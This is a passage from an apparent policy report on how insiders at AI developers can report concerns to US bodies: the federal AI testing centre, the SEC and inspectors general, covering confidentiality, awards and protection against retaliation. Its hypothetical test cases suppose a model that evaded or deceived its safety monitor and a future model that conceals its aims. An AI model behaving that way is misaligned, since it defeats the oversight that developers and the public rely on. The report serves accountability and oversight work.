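For any stronger response, the centre would have to pass the tip on. It works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, administers the export controls that took Anthropic's most advanced models offline in June 2026. The centre could also refer a suspected crime to the Justice Department. But few of these bodies would have an obvious interest in a violation of state law or a misleading safety statement, and an insider may not want the evidence to reach some of them.

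The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids a federal agency to share records about a person, including a source's name, without that person's written consent, but it has many exceptions, including one for requests from law-enforcement agencies. It covers only records that the agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier, so a tip filed under the company's name could fall outside it. It also protects only US citizens and permanent residents. Many AI researchers in California are on temporary visas and would have to weigh this before giving their names to an office that works with the Department of Homeland Security.

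### The shield for research agreements

Companies share secrets with federal laboratories partly because federal law protects what they disclose during joint research. A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute resources, such as staff or equipment, to a specified project. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), the government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner through the research. The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold information that another statute requires them to keep secret, so they can also withhold the partner's information from public-records requests. The laboratory may provide similar protection for up to five years for information that the joint research produces.

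A testing agreement qualifies if it meets the statutory definition. A short memorandum that provides for access to a model but does not commit either side to specified research might not meet it.

Even a proper research agreement would probably not cover an unsolicited tip. The protection applies to information obtained "from a non-Federal party participating in" the agreement, and that party is the company. An engineer who sends the centre an internal review without permission is not acting for the company, and the centre did not obtain the review through the joint research. The company could argue that the engineer took part in the testing and that the tip resulted from it, but this would be an odd argument to make about a document it never meant to share.

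Without the shield, the material still has the protections that apply to any federal agency. The Trade Secrets Act covers information that reaches officials in the course of their work, whoever sent it, and the exemption for confidential business information should cover most internal company documents. But to show that a document is confidential, the agency may need evidence that the company keeps it private, and the obvious way to get that evidence is to ask the company. A journalist's records request could therefore lead the company to discover the leak. Even if the shield applied, it would not protect the engineer's name, because it covers commercial information, not the identity of a source.

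An insider who wants the government to act could also benefit from being outside the statute's confidentiality protection. The statute forbids disclosure and has no explicit exception for enforcement agencies, so a company whose misconduct came to light in a joint test could argue that the centre must not give the evidence to a prosecutor. That argument would be weaker for a document that came from an employee.

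### Dependence on the companies

Like the UK institute, the centre sees unreleased models only while developers allow it. If word spread that the centre acted on employees' tips, company lawyers would advise staff to say less during joint tests. Officials would know this when a tip arrived, and their easiest response would be to raise the matter informally with a contact at the company. That might fix the problem, but it would also start a search for the source. The mandate encourages this response by making the centre industry's point of contact in the government.

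Companies also depend on the centre, however. They benefit from a credible government tester, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. A developer that refused access would be refusing the department that can restrict its exports. The UK institute kept its partners after publishing embarrassing findings about their models, and an American centre with a secure budget and a permanent director might be able to do the same.

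A better case for the centre is that it could advise another agency without dealing with the source. A prosecutor or securities lawyer who receives transcripts needs someone to explain whether they show a model deceiving its monitor. The centre's staff have tested models from several developers before release, so they know what ordinary failures look like, and they can ask a company a technical question without alarming it. The enforcement agency would withhold the source's name from the centre, keep the legal powers, and send only the pages that needed interpreting.

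American aviation has divided the work this way since 1976. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes their names before passing the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use those reports to punish the people who filed them, except where they concern accidents or crimes. People trust NASA with the reports largely because it can't punish anyone. But NASA doesn't need the airlines' permission to do its work, and most of the reports don't accuse a powerful company of lying.

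The advisory role could also create a conflict of interest. The centre might be testing the accused company's next model at the same time, and the few people qualified to read the transcripts would probably be the ones running the test. An enforcement agency could ask for advisers who had no current work with that company, but an office this small may not have any. The agency would also want an assurance that the file would not reach the White House, which is hard to give under the informal reporting arrangement.

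### The two test disclosures

Section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity should both cover a confidential report to the centre about the concealed incident. The centre's staff should be able to interpret the transcripts because its research on cheating agents is closely related.

They would then need the logs that the engineer could not copy. Their new guidance on incidents would give them a natural reason to ask all five partner companies whether any model had evaded monitoring during internal use, without singling out the engineer's employer. The employer could decline to answer. If it repeated its public denial to the centre, it would risk committing a federal crime in addition to the state violations.

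Referring the disclosure to another body is the harder step for the centre. The obvious recipient is California's attorney general, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The centre reports informally to the White House, so it may hesitate to help a state enforce one of those laws. The engineer would do better to go directly to the attorney general, who could then ask the centre for technical help.

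The centre should count as a "federal authority" under SB 53 because it is an office of the Commerce Department. In the lawful danger case, it could therefore receive the warning on the same terms as California's attorney general. There would be the same doubt about whether the research engineer is a covered employee, and the same risk in handing over the training plan.

The centre could do little with the memo, because its mandate concerns demonstrable risks and the memo is a prediction about a model that does not exist yet. Export controls restrict who may receive a model but do not stop an American company from training one. The centre could offer to test the company's monitoring on the agents the company already uses, since those agents will choose the training tasks. Six weeks might be enough for a limited test if the company agreed immediately.

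The center could also brief the Super Intelligence Force. If the engineer wrote in early December, the run would begin in mid-January and the task force's report would be due two or three weeks later, when the agents would already be rewriting the training code. If the White House wanted to intervene, a call from Clayton to the chief executive could accomplish more than any test. But Trump promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, so an insider should not count on such a call.

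## The US Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Unlike the Commerce Department's testing centre, it can subpoena a company's records. Federal law also requires it to protect a whistleblower's identity and to pay the whistleblower a share of the money a case brings in, if the amount is large enough. But its job is to protect investors, so it can act on a dangerous model only if the developer has misled its investors.

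### How a safety problem becomes a securities problem

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, or to leave out a fact whose omission makes their other statements misleading. The rule covers private companies too, because a start-up that sells shares to a venture fund is selling securities. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised money with false claims about its technology.

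A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company. That test suits AI risk fairly well, since a small chance of an accident that would ruin a developer could matter more to investors than a near-certain fine.

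In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate Rule 10b-5(b) by omitting a fact unless the omission makes something it did say misleading. An insider's best evidence is therefore an internal document that contradicts a public statement.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent, learned of a flaw that had exposed the data of users of its Google+ social network. It did not make the flaw public, and it disclosed no new risks in its next quarterly reports to investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue over those reports. A developer that tells investors its models "could" evade monitoring, when one already has, would face much the same argument.

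### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its offering document on 1 June and announced this the same day (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October, then listed its shares on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic was the first company devoted solely to AI to go public. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which also train frontier models, have been listed for years.

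The listing made Anthropic answerable for much more than it was as a private company. A registration statement must describe the main risks of buying the shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable to buyers if that document contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required, even if nobody meant to deceive. Anthropic must now also publish regular reports certified by its chief executive and finance chief.

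The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing run to more than 90 pages, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, 2026, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*). It also warned that its views on safety could make it a political target (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

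Warnings this broad make an insider's task harder. Investors have already been told that the technology might end humanity, so the insider needs a specific fact that the general warning conceals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks such facts could exist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He also says that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, evidence that AI agents are doing this work unreliably would interest investors for purely commercial reasons.

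Rule 10b-5 and most of the SEC's whistleblower rules also apply to OpenAI, which is still private. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that lawyers were already working on its offering documents in the autumn. The months before a listing may be the best time to send the SEC a tip, because its staff review the draft registration statement and question the company, which cannot sell the shares until the registration takes effect. At Anthropic, nearly five months passed between the confidential draft and the public filing. A question about model monitoring would have far more force during the review than a year after the sale, provided that the staff who handle tips passed the tip to the staff reviewing the draft.

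### How to send a tip

A source reports a suspected violation on Form TCR ("tips, complaints and referrals"), either through the SEC's website or on paper. The source explains who did what, how they know and what documents support the claim. Anyone who wants to qualify for an award must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. Only individuals can be whistleblowers, so METR could not file as an organisation, but one of its researchers could.

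Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes that people who are not US citizens can receive SEC awards, and AIWI reports that a fifth of the awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. This makes the SEC safer than the testing centre for researchers on temporary visas.

A source who wants to stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award must file through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the source's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and gives the SEC only the lawyer's own contact details. Investigators can ask the source technical questions through the lawyer. The source has to reveal their identity to the SEC only before it pays an award. People can also send anonymous tips without a lawyer, but they then cannot receive an award.

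For sources who do give their names, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids the SEC to disclose any information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". That should cover the source's name and also any document that could identify them, such as an internal review that only eleven people could open. The Act also exempts such information from the Freedom of Information Act. The two main exceptions are that the SEC may have to give the information to a defendant in a public proceeding, and that it may share it with prosecutors, certain other regulators and foreign securities authorities. American bodies that receive it this way must also keep it confidential, and foreign ones must give confidentiality assurances that satisfy the SEC. By contrast, California's two offices can legally forward a report with the employee's name on it.

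The SEC's programme is much weaker at keeping sources informed. It has no deadline for replying and generally does not tell a source whether it has opened an investigation, so an engineer who files a tip may hear nothing for years.

### Awards

Once the SEC wins a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice, and whistleblowers have 90 days to claim an award. It must then pay between 10% and 30% of the money it collects to those whose original information led to the result. It usually starts from 30% when that would be $5 million or less. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), awards come from a fund financed by penalties, so investors do not pay for them.

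The SEC can reduce an award if the source delayed reporting or took part in the wrongdoing. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. In July 2026 it faulted a whistleblower for waiting at least 27 months, including about a year after hiring a lawyer, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden. The source must also provide the information voluntarily, which means before the SEC asks them about the subject.

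Safety staff could also be denied awards, because SEC rules generally exclude people who learned the information in a compliance or internal-audit job, or at a firm hired to do that work. Exceptions include one for people who told the company's leaders at least 120 days earlier. A developer might argue that the staff who check its models against its safety framework have compliance jobs. The argument would be stronger against the outside auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord. People excluded from awards can still report, and the SEC still has to protect their identity.

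Awards have been erratic. In the 2023 fiscal year the SEC awarded $600 million to 68 people, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The later figures, collected mainly by WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), show a fall and a partial recovery:

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | Enforcement actions | Whistleblower awards | People receiving awards |
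|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | 456 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | 348 | more than $158 million | 65 |

The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by August it had awarded $88 million, and Wang found that three people had received nearly 90% of it. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) is a commentary by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Smoak calls the agency more "stingy" than it used to be but thinks it still strongly supports the programme.

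Many insiders at frontier developers own valuable shares in their employer, and a successful case could reduce the value of those shares. A possible award may therefore matter less to them than confidentiality.

### Agreements that impede reports, and the OpenAI complaint

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes someone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break this rule even if it hasn't misled investors or built a dangerous product. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from reporting to the SEC.

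In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would have barred employees from criticising the company indefinitely, even using only public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards, and made no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms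 from its exit process. According to Cleary Gottlieb, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the company about the agreements that August.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint. It rarely says when it has dropped a matter, so the complaint may have failed or may still be open. The law firm Debevoise observed in March 2026 that the agency had de-emphasised Rule 21F-17 cases against companies (*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI made its most visible changes after press coverage and before the complaint became public, so the episode is better evidence of journalists' influence than of the SEC's. Rule 21F-17 remains in force, and an insider can still rely on it if an employer threatens to sue over a report to the SEC.

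### Two laws against retaliation

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which lets whistleblowers recover twice their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which Somers had not done. The SEC has since specified that the report must be in writing and must come before the retaliation.

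Somers might have won under the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud internally, but he missed its deadline for filing a complaint. The two laws differ in ways that matter at AI companies.

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Any, including private companies | Listed companies, others that file reports with the SEC, and their contractors |
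| Protected recipients | The SEC, in writing | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| Deadline | Generally up to six years, in a federal court | 180 days, first to the Labor Department |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation for other losses, legal costs |

Since Anthropic's listing, Sarbanes-Oxley has protected its employees who tell a manager that they suspect a fraud on shareholders. Like Somers, an OpenAI employee who tells only a manager has no federal protection, though state law may offer some. To gain federal protection, the employee would have to write to the SEC before the company retaliated.

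In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects the staff of a listed company's contractors. A tester at an outside evaluation firm might therefore have a claim if that firm dismissed them for reporting a fraud on a developer's shareholders, although lower courts have interpreted the ruling narrowly. Unpaid testers have no employer to sue, but they can still send the SEC a tip and claim an award. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Court ruled that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed them without the report.

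Both laws require only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law. Neither protects a warning that has nothing to do with investors.

### The Madoff tips

The SEC's worst and best-documented failure with a technical tip was its handling of Harry Markopolos's warnings about Bernard Madoff, a well-known Wall Street trader who secretly managed money for thousands of clients. Markopolos was a portfolio manager in Boston whose firm wanted to copy Madoff's results. Within hours of studying the figures, he concluded that they were impossible. He took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000, again in 2001, and in October 2005 in a memo titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud".

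His argument needed some knowledge of finance but no inside information. Madoff said he bought shares in large companies and used options, contracts whose value depends on a later market price, to limit gains and losses. A portfolio like that should still have fallen when the market fell, but Madoff reported a profit almost every month. Markopolos also calculated that too few of the relevant options existed to cover the sums Madoff claimed to manage. The 2005 memo listed about 30 warning signs and called it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

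Madoff confessed in December 2008, when clients were withdrawing more than he could pay. Their statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of them thorough. Kotz found no evidence that Madoff had improperly influenced the staff.

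The Boston office took the 2005 memo seriously and sent it to New York with a strong recommendation. The New York investigators were almost immediately sceptical, partly because Markopolos was neither an insider nor an investor. According to Kotz, they failed to appreciate his analysis and focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They gave much of the work to an inexperienced lawyer.

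They also missed several chances to check the claims in ways that didn't require understanding the mathematics. Madoff gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, the clearing house that records who holds shares. Nobody followed it up, though he later told Kotz he had expected it to expose him. The investigators asked another regulator whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, learned that he had held none, and took no further steps. They drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly his trading partners but never sent it. Kotz concluded that a single inquiry of this kind could have revealed the fraud. Instead, Madoff registered as an adviser, and the SEC closed the case.

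The Madoff case suggests that the SEC would take an insider with documents more seriously than it took Markopolos, but some lessons from the case do not apply to AI. Investigators could have checked Madoff's trades with a clearing house, which had no reason to lie. No comparable body keeps an independent record of a model's activity. A cloud provider may host the servers, but it does not normally read the transcripts, so the SEC would depend on the developer's own logs, which can be unreliable, as in the Hugging Face breach.

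### The reforms since Madoff, and the cuts since 2025

After the scandal the SEC set up specialised enforcement units, hired people with trading experience and began to manage all tips in one central system. In 2009 the commissioners also let the head of enforcement open formal investigations, in which staff can issue subpoenas, without a commission vote on each one. Dodd-Frank added the awards in 2010. Until then, the SEC could pay informants only in insider-trading cases.

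The commissioners took back that authority in March 2025, so staff may now need their approval before issuing a subpoena over a tip about a politically sensitive company. According to Outten & Golden (2026), the agency's headcount fell by 17% in the 2025 fiscal year, and the agency consolidated field offices and disbanded some enforcement units. It closed 1,095 matters that year without bringing a case, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026).

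The SEC has had fewer staff to read more tips. It received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, up from roughly 24,980 the year before (Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*). These totals are misleading because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2024. Without theirs, the number was flat between 2023 and 2024 (Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*), then rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000 in 2025. The SEC received a record 53,753 complaints and referrals of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

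The agency's leaders say that case counts are a poor measure of success. Their stated priorities are fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and financial misreporting, especially where small investors lose money. WilmerHale expects the leaders to press staff to open more cases in these areas. A tip about a listed developer with millions of small investors would fit these priorities if it concerned a clear falsehood.

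### Could the SEC assess evidence about a model?

In its first AI cases, the SEC has mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI did. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about using AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, had misled investors about how much human help its order-taking system needed. That April it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming the app's purchases were automated when human contractors completed them. The law firm Debevoise counted only one AI fraud case in the agency's first year or so under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.

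In all four of these cases, investigators could establish the truth from business records and interviews, without having to decide why a model behaved as it did. The SEC has also received technical disclosures from Frances Haugen about Facebook and from Peiter Zatko about Twitter. Both of them went to Congress as well.

The closest precedent for a false safety statement concerns cybersecurity. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to enter government networks. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the SEC proceed with its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. That ruling helps insiders because it indicates that a statement written for customers can also mislead investors. But the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, which suggests it has little interest in disputes over technical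 safeguards.

The agency's unit for cyber and emerging technologies, created in February 2025, started with about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists. The enforcement division also hired technologists and data specialists in the 2026 fiscal year (SEC, 2026). A new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics is expected to help it spot anomalies and review documents faster. These staff may know how to use AI for investigations, but that does not equip them to tell whether a misleading summary in a transcript was deception or an ordinary error.

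The SEC could probably not answer that question alone, but it could hire an expert witness or ask the government's testing centre, both of which are routine for an agency that litigates. Much also depends on how the insider presents the evidence. Markopolos gave the investigators an argument they had to follow and check. They would have much less to work out if an insider gave them an internal review documenting that a model deceived its monitor, along with a public statement that this had never happened.

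### The two test disclosures

The SEC is a good place to report the concealed incident if the company has listed shares. The engineer could file anonymously through a lawyer. Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal trade-secret immunity and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code should all apply. Rule 21F-17 would stop the company from using a nondisclosure agreement to punish the engineer for reporting.

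The main evidence is the company's published claim that monitoring had found no case of evasion, whether or not that claim also breaks California's ban on false safety statements. The message thread in which a manager decides against reporting would help show that the company knew the claim was false. Investigators could subpoena the missing logs. To protect the engineer, they could request all records behind the company's public statements on monitoring instead of naming the nine days in question.

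An investor would want to know that the company had hidden the incident, because a similar failure can be expensive, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. The company would probably argue that the incident was not material, since nobody outside had been harmed and staff had repaired the monitor, but the incident might still expose it to a similar suit.

If the company is private, the SEC also has to connect the false statement to a sale of securities. That is easy if executives repeated the claim to investors in a funding round, but the engineer may not know whether they did. The engineer's own stock grants might provide that connection. Under SEC Rule 701, private companies that grant their staff more than $10 million of stock in a year must tell them about the risks of owning it. A frontier developer of this size almost certainly grants that much, so the engineer may have received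 a document that describes the company's monitoring.

The lawful danger is harder to fit into securities law, because the company has broken no safety rule and published nothing false. But a filing can contain only true statements and still leave out something investors need. If the company is listed and its risk disclosures warn only that AI models "may behave unexpectedly", the memo could show that they omit a specific danger staff have raised with executives. The company's claims about its monitoring could also mislead if they leave out that four members of its safety team expect the monitoring to miss a model that conceals its aims.

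An engineer who reasonably believes this would be reporting a suspected violation of securities law, so the trade-secret immunity would apply. None of the other American bodies can offer that immunity in this case as long as the memo shows only a danger. With it, the engineer could give the SEC the training plan as well as the memo, in confidence. The belief has to be genuine, because a court would not be persuaded by a securities theory that the engineer had invented to cover a general warning about AI.

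The company's defence would be strong. Other competent researchers think the memo overstates the danger, and the company can say that its executives weighed both views. If its filings, like Anthropic's, warn that models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, it can also say that it has already told investors about almost exactly this risk. Before Anthropic filed, the commentary site The State of AI argued that disclosure rules assume the worst outcome is financial. SEC staff trained to estimate investors' losses may not know how to handle a risk that would harm everyone else far more.

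The SEC could not stop the training run either. It might take two years to bring a case, and its powers concern disclosure and the sale of shares. But a listed company's lawyers have to decide what its next report should contain. If the company had listed recently and kept its accounts by calendar year, its annual report for 2026 would probably be due at the end of March, about two and a half months into the run. An SEC question about the memo before then could lead the company to describe the danger publicly, and people with more power over the run than the SEC could then read about it.

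## Inspectors general in the US government

More than 70 federal agencies have an inspector general, who audits the agency, investigates fraud and misconduct in its programmes, and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. David Kotz held this post at the SEC when he documented its failure to act on the Madoff tips. An inspector general oversees an agency rather than an industry, so the office can normally look into an AI developer only when the company has a contract or grant from that agency. Insiders at such companies get unusually broad legal protection, because federal law covers warnings about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a rule.

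### What the office can do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles inspectors general to see their agency's records and to subpoena documents from private companies. The Defense Department's inspector general can also compel people to testify. Inspectors general cannot fine a company or order it to stop doing something, but they publish findings, recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. The agency can then withhold payment, cancel a contract or bar the company from federal work, which could cost a large supplier far more than the fines in California's SB 53.

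### Which developers have federal contracts

Google and Microsoft are the clearest cases. Both have sold software to the government for years and share in a Defense Department cloud-computing contract, awarded in 2022 and worth up to $9 billion. xAI's owner, SpaceX, launches satellites for the Defense Department and astronauts for NASA, but xAI's staff might have to show that SpaceX's contracts cover them.

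The contractor status of OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with both companies and with Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's was due to end in July 2026 and Anthropic's was to last two years. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about limits on military uses of Claude, and the company went to court. Meta's best-known arrangement, from September 2025, lets agencies use its Llama models for free and may not count as a contract.

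OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements were "other transaction" agreements, which the department uses to buy prototypes without following ordinary procurement law. The defence whistleblower statute protects the staff of contractors and grantees, and a company could argue that a supplier under such an agreement is neither. Agencies also buy AI products through resellers, and it is unclear whether this makes the developer a subcontractor. Employees can look up most unclassified awards in the government's public spending database, but may need a lawyer to tell them whether a particular award gives them whistleblower protection.

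### The contractor whistleblower law

Two nearly identical statutes protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and people who work for an agency under a personal services contract. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* covers most civilian agencies, and section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* covers the Defense Department and NASA. Employees, including researchers, can qualify without working on the federal contract. An outside evaluator's staff are covered if the evaluator has a federal grant or a subcontract, but unpaid testers are not.

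The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, or gross waste of federal funds
- abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of law related to a contract or grant
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

A danger can qualify without a violation of law, because the list includes violations separately. Whether the danger must relate to the contract is less clear. Section 4701 lists danger as a separate item that does not mention contracts. Section 4712 puts the whole list in one sentence, and a court could apply the closing words, "related to a Federal contract", to violations alone or to dangers as well. Officials have tended to assume a link. The Small Business Administration's guide, *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, describes the law as protecting disclosures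 about a federal grant or contract. An insider would be safer explaining how the danger could affect something the government buys.

The law for federal employees also uses the words "substantial and specific". A federal appeals court interpreted them in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A prediction about a future model would rate highly on seriousness but poorly on timing.

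Neither statute sets a minimum number of deaths, unlike SB 53, and neither limits protection to staff who assess risk. The permitted recipients are:

- an inspector general
- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing the contract or grant
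- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law-enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating misconduct

The federal testing centre is not on this list unless one of its staff oversees a relevant contract or grant. Its testing agreements with developers probably do not count as relevant contracts or grants, because the law on cooperative research agreements distinguishes such agreements from procurement contracts.

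An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege anything the law forbids or has already gone through another proceeding. The office has 180 days to report, and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate the employee, pay back pay and other damages, and cover legal costs. If the agency refuses, or has not decided within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof are the same as under SB 53.

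These deadlines apply only to the retaliation complaint. Neither statute requires an inspector general to investigate the reported danger, or to tell the source whether anyone has looked into it. An engineer could therefore get their job back while the hazard they reported continued.

### The bill in Congress

On 29 April 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to strengthen both statutes, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's release *At Peters' Urging, Senate Passes Peters & Grassley Bipartisan Legislation*. The release describes a loophole in current law, which bars a company from punishing a whistleblower at a federal official's request unless the official has the authority to give that order and the company has no discretion to refuse. The bill would establish that officials have no authority to request a reprisal, and would allow agencies to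 discipline officials who request one.

The Senate then passed a new version, S. 4631, on 21 May (U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026)). The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would protect contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their employees, which could help a self-employed AI evaluator. It would also protect former employees who made their disclosure before they left. Staff could refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, and a company could not use an arbitration clause to keep their case out of court.

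H.R. 5578 would also move the words about danger into a separate item in section 4712, as in the defence statute. That should help someone whose warning has no direct connection to a contract. But when Representative Eric Burlison presented the bill, he described the danger as one "related to a contract or grant", and a company's lawyers would quote him to argue that the connection is still required.

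The headline of FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* is misleading, since according to the article the two chambers still had to settle their differences, including the House bill's omission of contractors for the intelligence agencies. On 30 November the House debated S. 4631 and postponed the vote after a member objected that too few members were present (Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026)). Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) lists the vote for the following day, on an amended text. If the House passes the amended bill, the Senate must approve it again before the new Congress begins in January, when unfinished bills lapse. Until the president signs a final version, insiders have to rely on existing law.

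### Choosing the right office

Someone who sends a tip to the wrong inspector general may still be legally protected, but the office will probably forward the tip or close it. Three offices have the clearest connection to frontier AI.

| Inspector general | Oversees | Disclosure that would fit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | The federal testing centre and the bureau that enforces export controls on chips | Officials suppressed a test result or ignored evidence of smuggling | A developer's own conduct, unless it deceived the department |
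| Defense Department | Military contracts and the military's use of AI | A supplier hid a failure in a model that the military uses | Models the military does not buy |
| Intelligence community | Programmes under the director of national intelligence | A model evaded controls on a classified system | Ordinary commercial work |

The Commerce Department's inspector general would be most useful to staff at the testing centre. An employee with evidence that political appointees had altered the centre's findings, as critics fear they might, could give it to the inspector general, whose office has the right to see the department's records. Reports of chip smuggling should go first to the export-control bureau, which can investigate the smuggler. The inspector general would only look at how the bureau had handled the case.

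In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of how the department and its contractors protected AI data and technology, and found weaknesses in their security controls. That experience is useful for checking whether a supplier restricts access to its model, but less useful for deciding whether a model has deceived its monitor.

### Urgent concerns about classified work

The contractor statutes do not apply to disclosures about the activities of an intelligence agency, or to anything an employee learned while providing services to one. The defence procurement rules in *Subpart 203.9* repeat the exclusion. The exclusion removes the protection from some of the people with the most sensitive evidence, such as an engineer who installs a model on an intelligence agency's network. A separate statute forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff, but it leaves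 enforcement to the president instead of the courts. None of these laws allows anyone to send classified material to an office that is not cleared to receive it.

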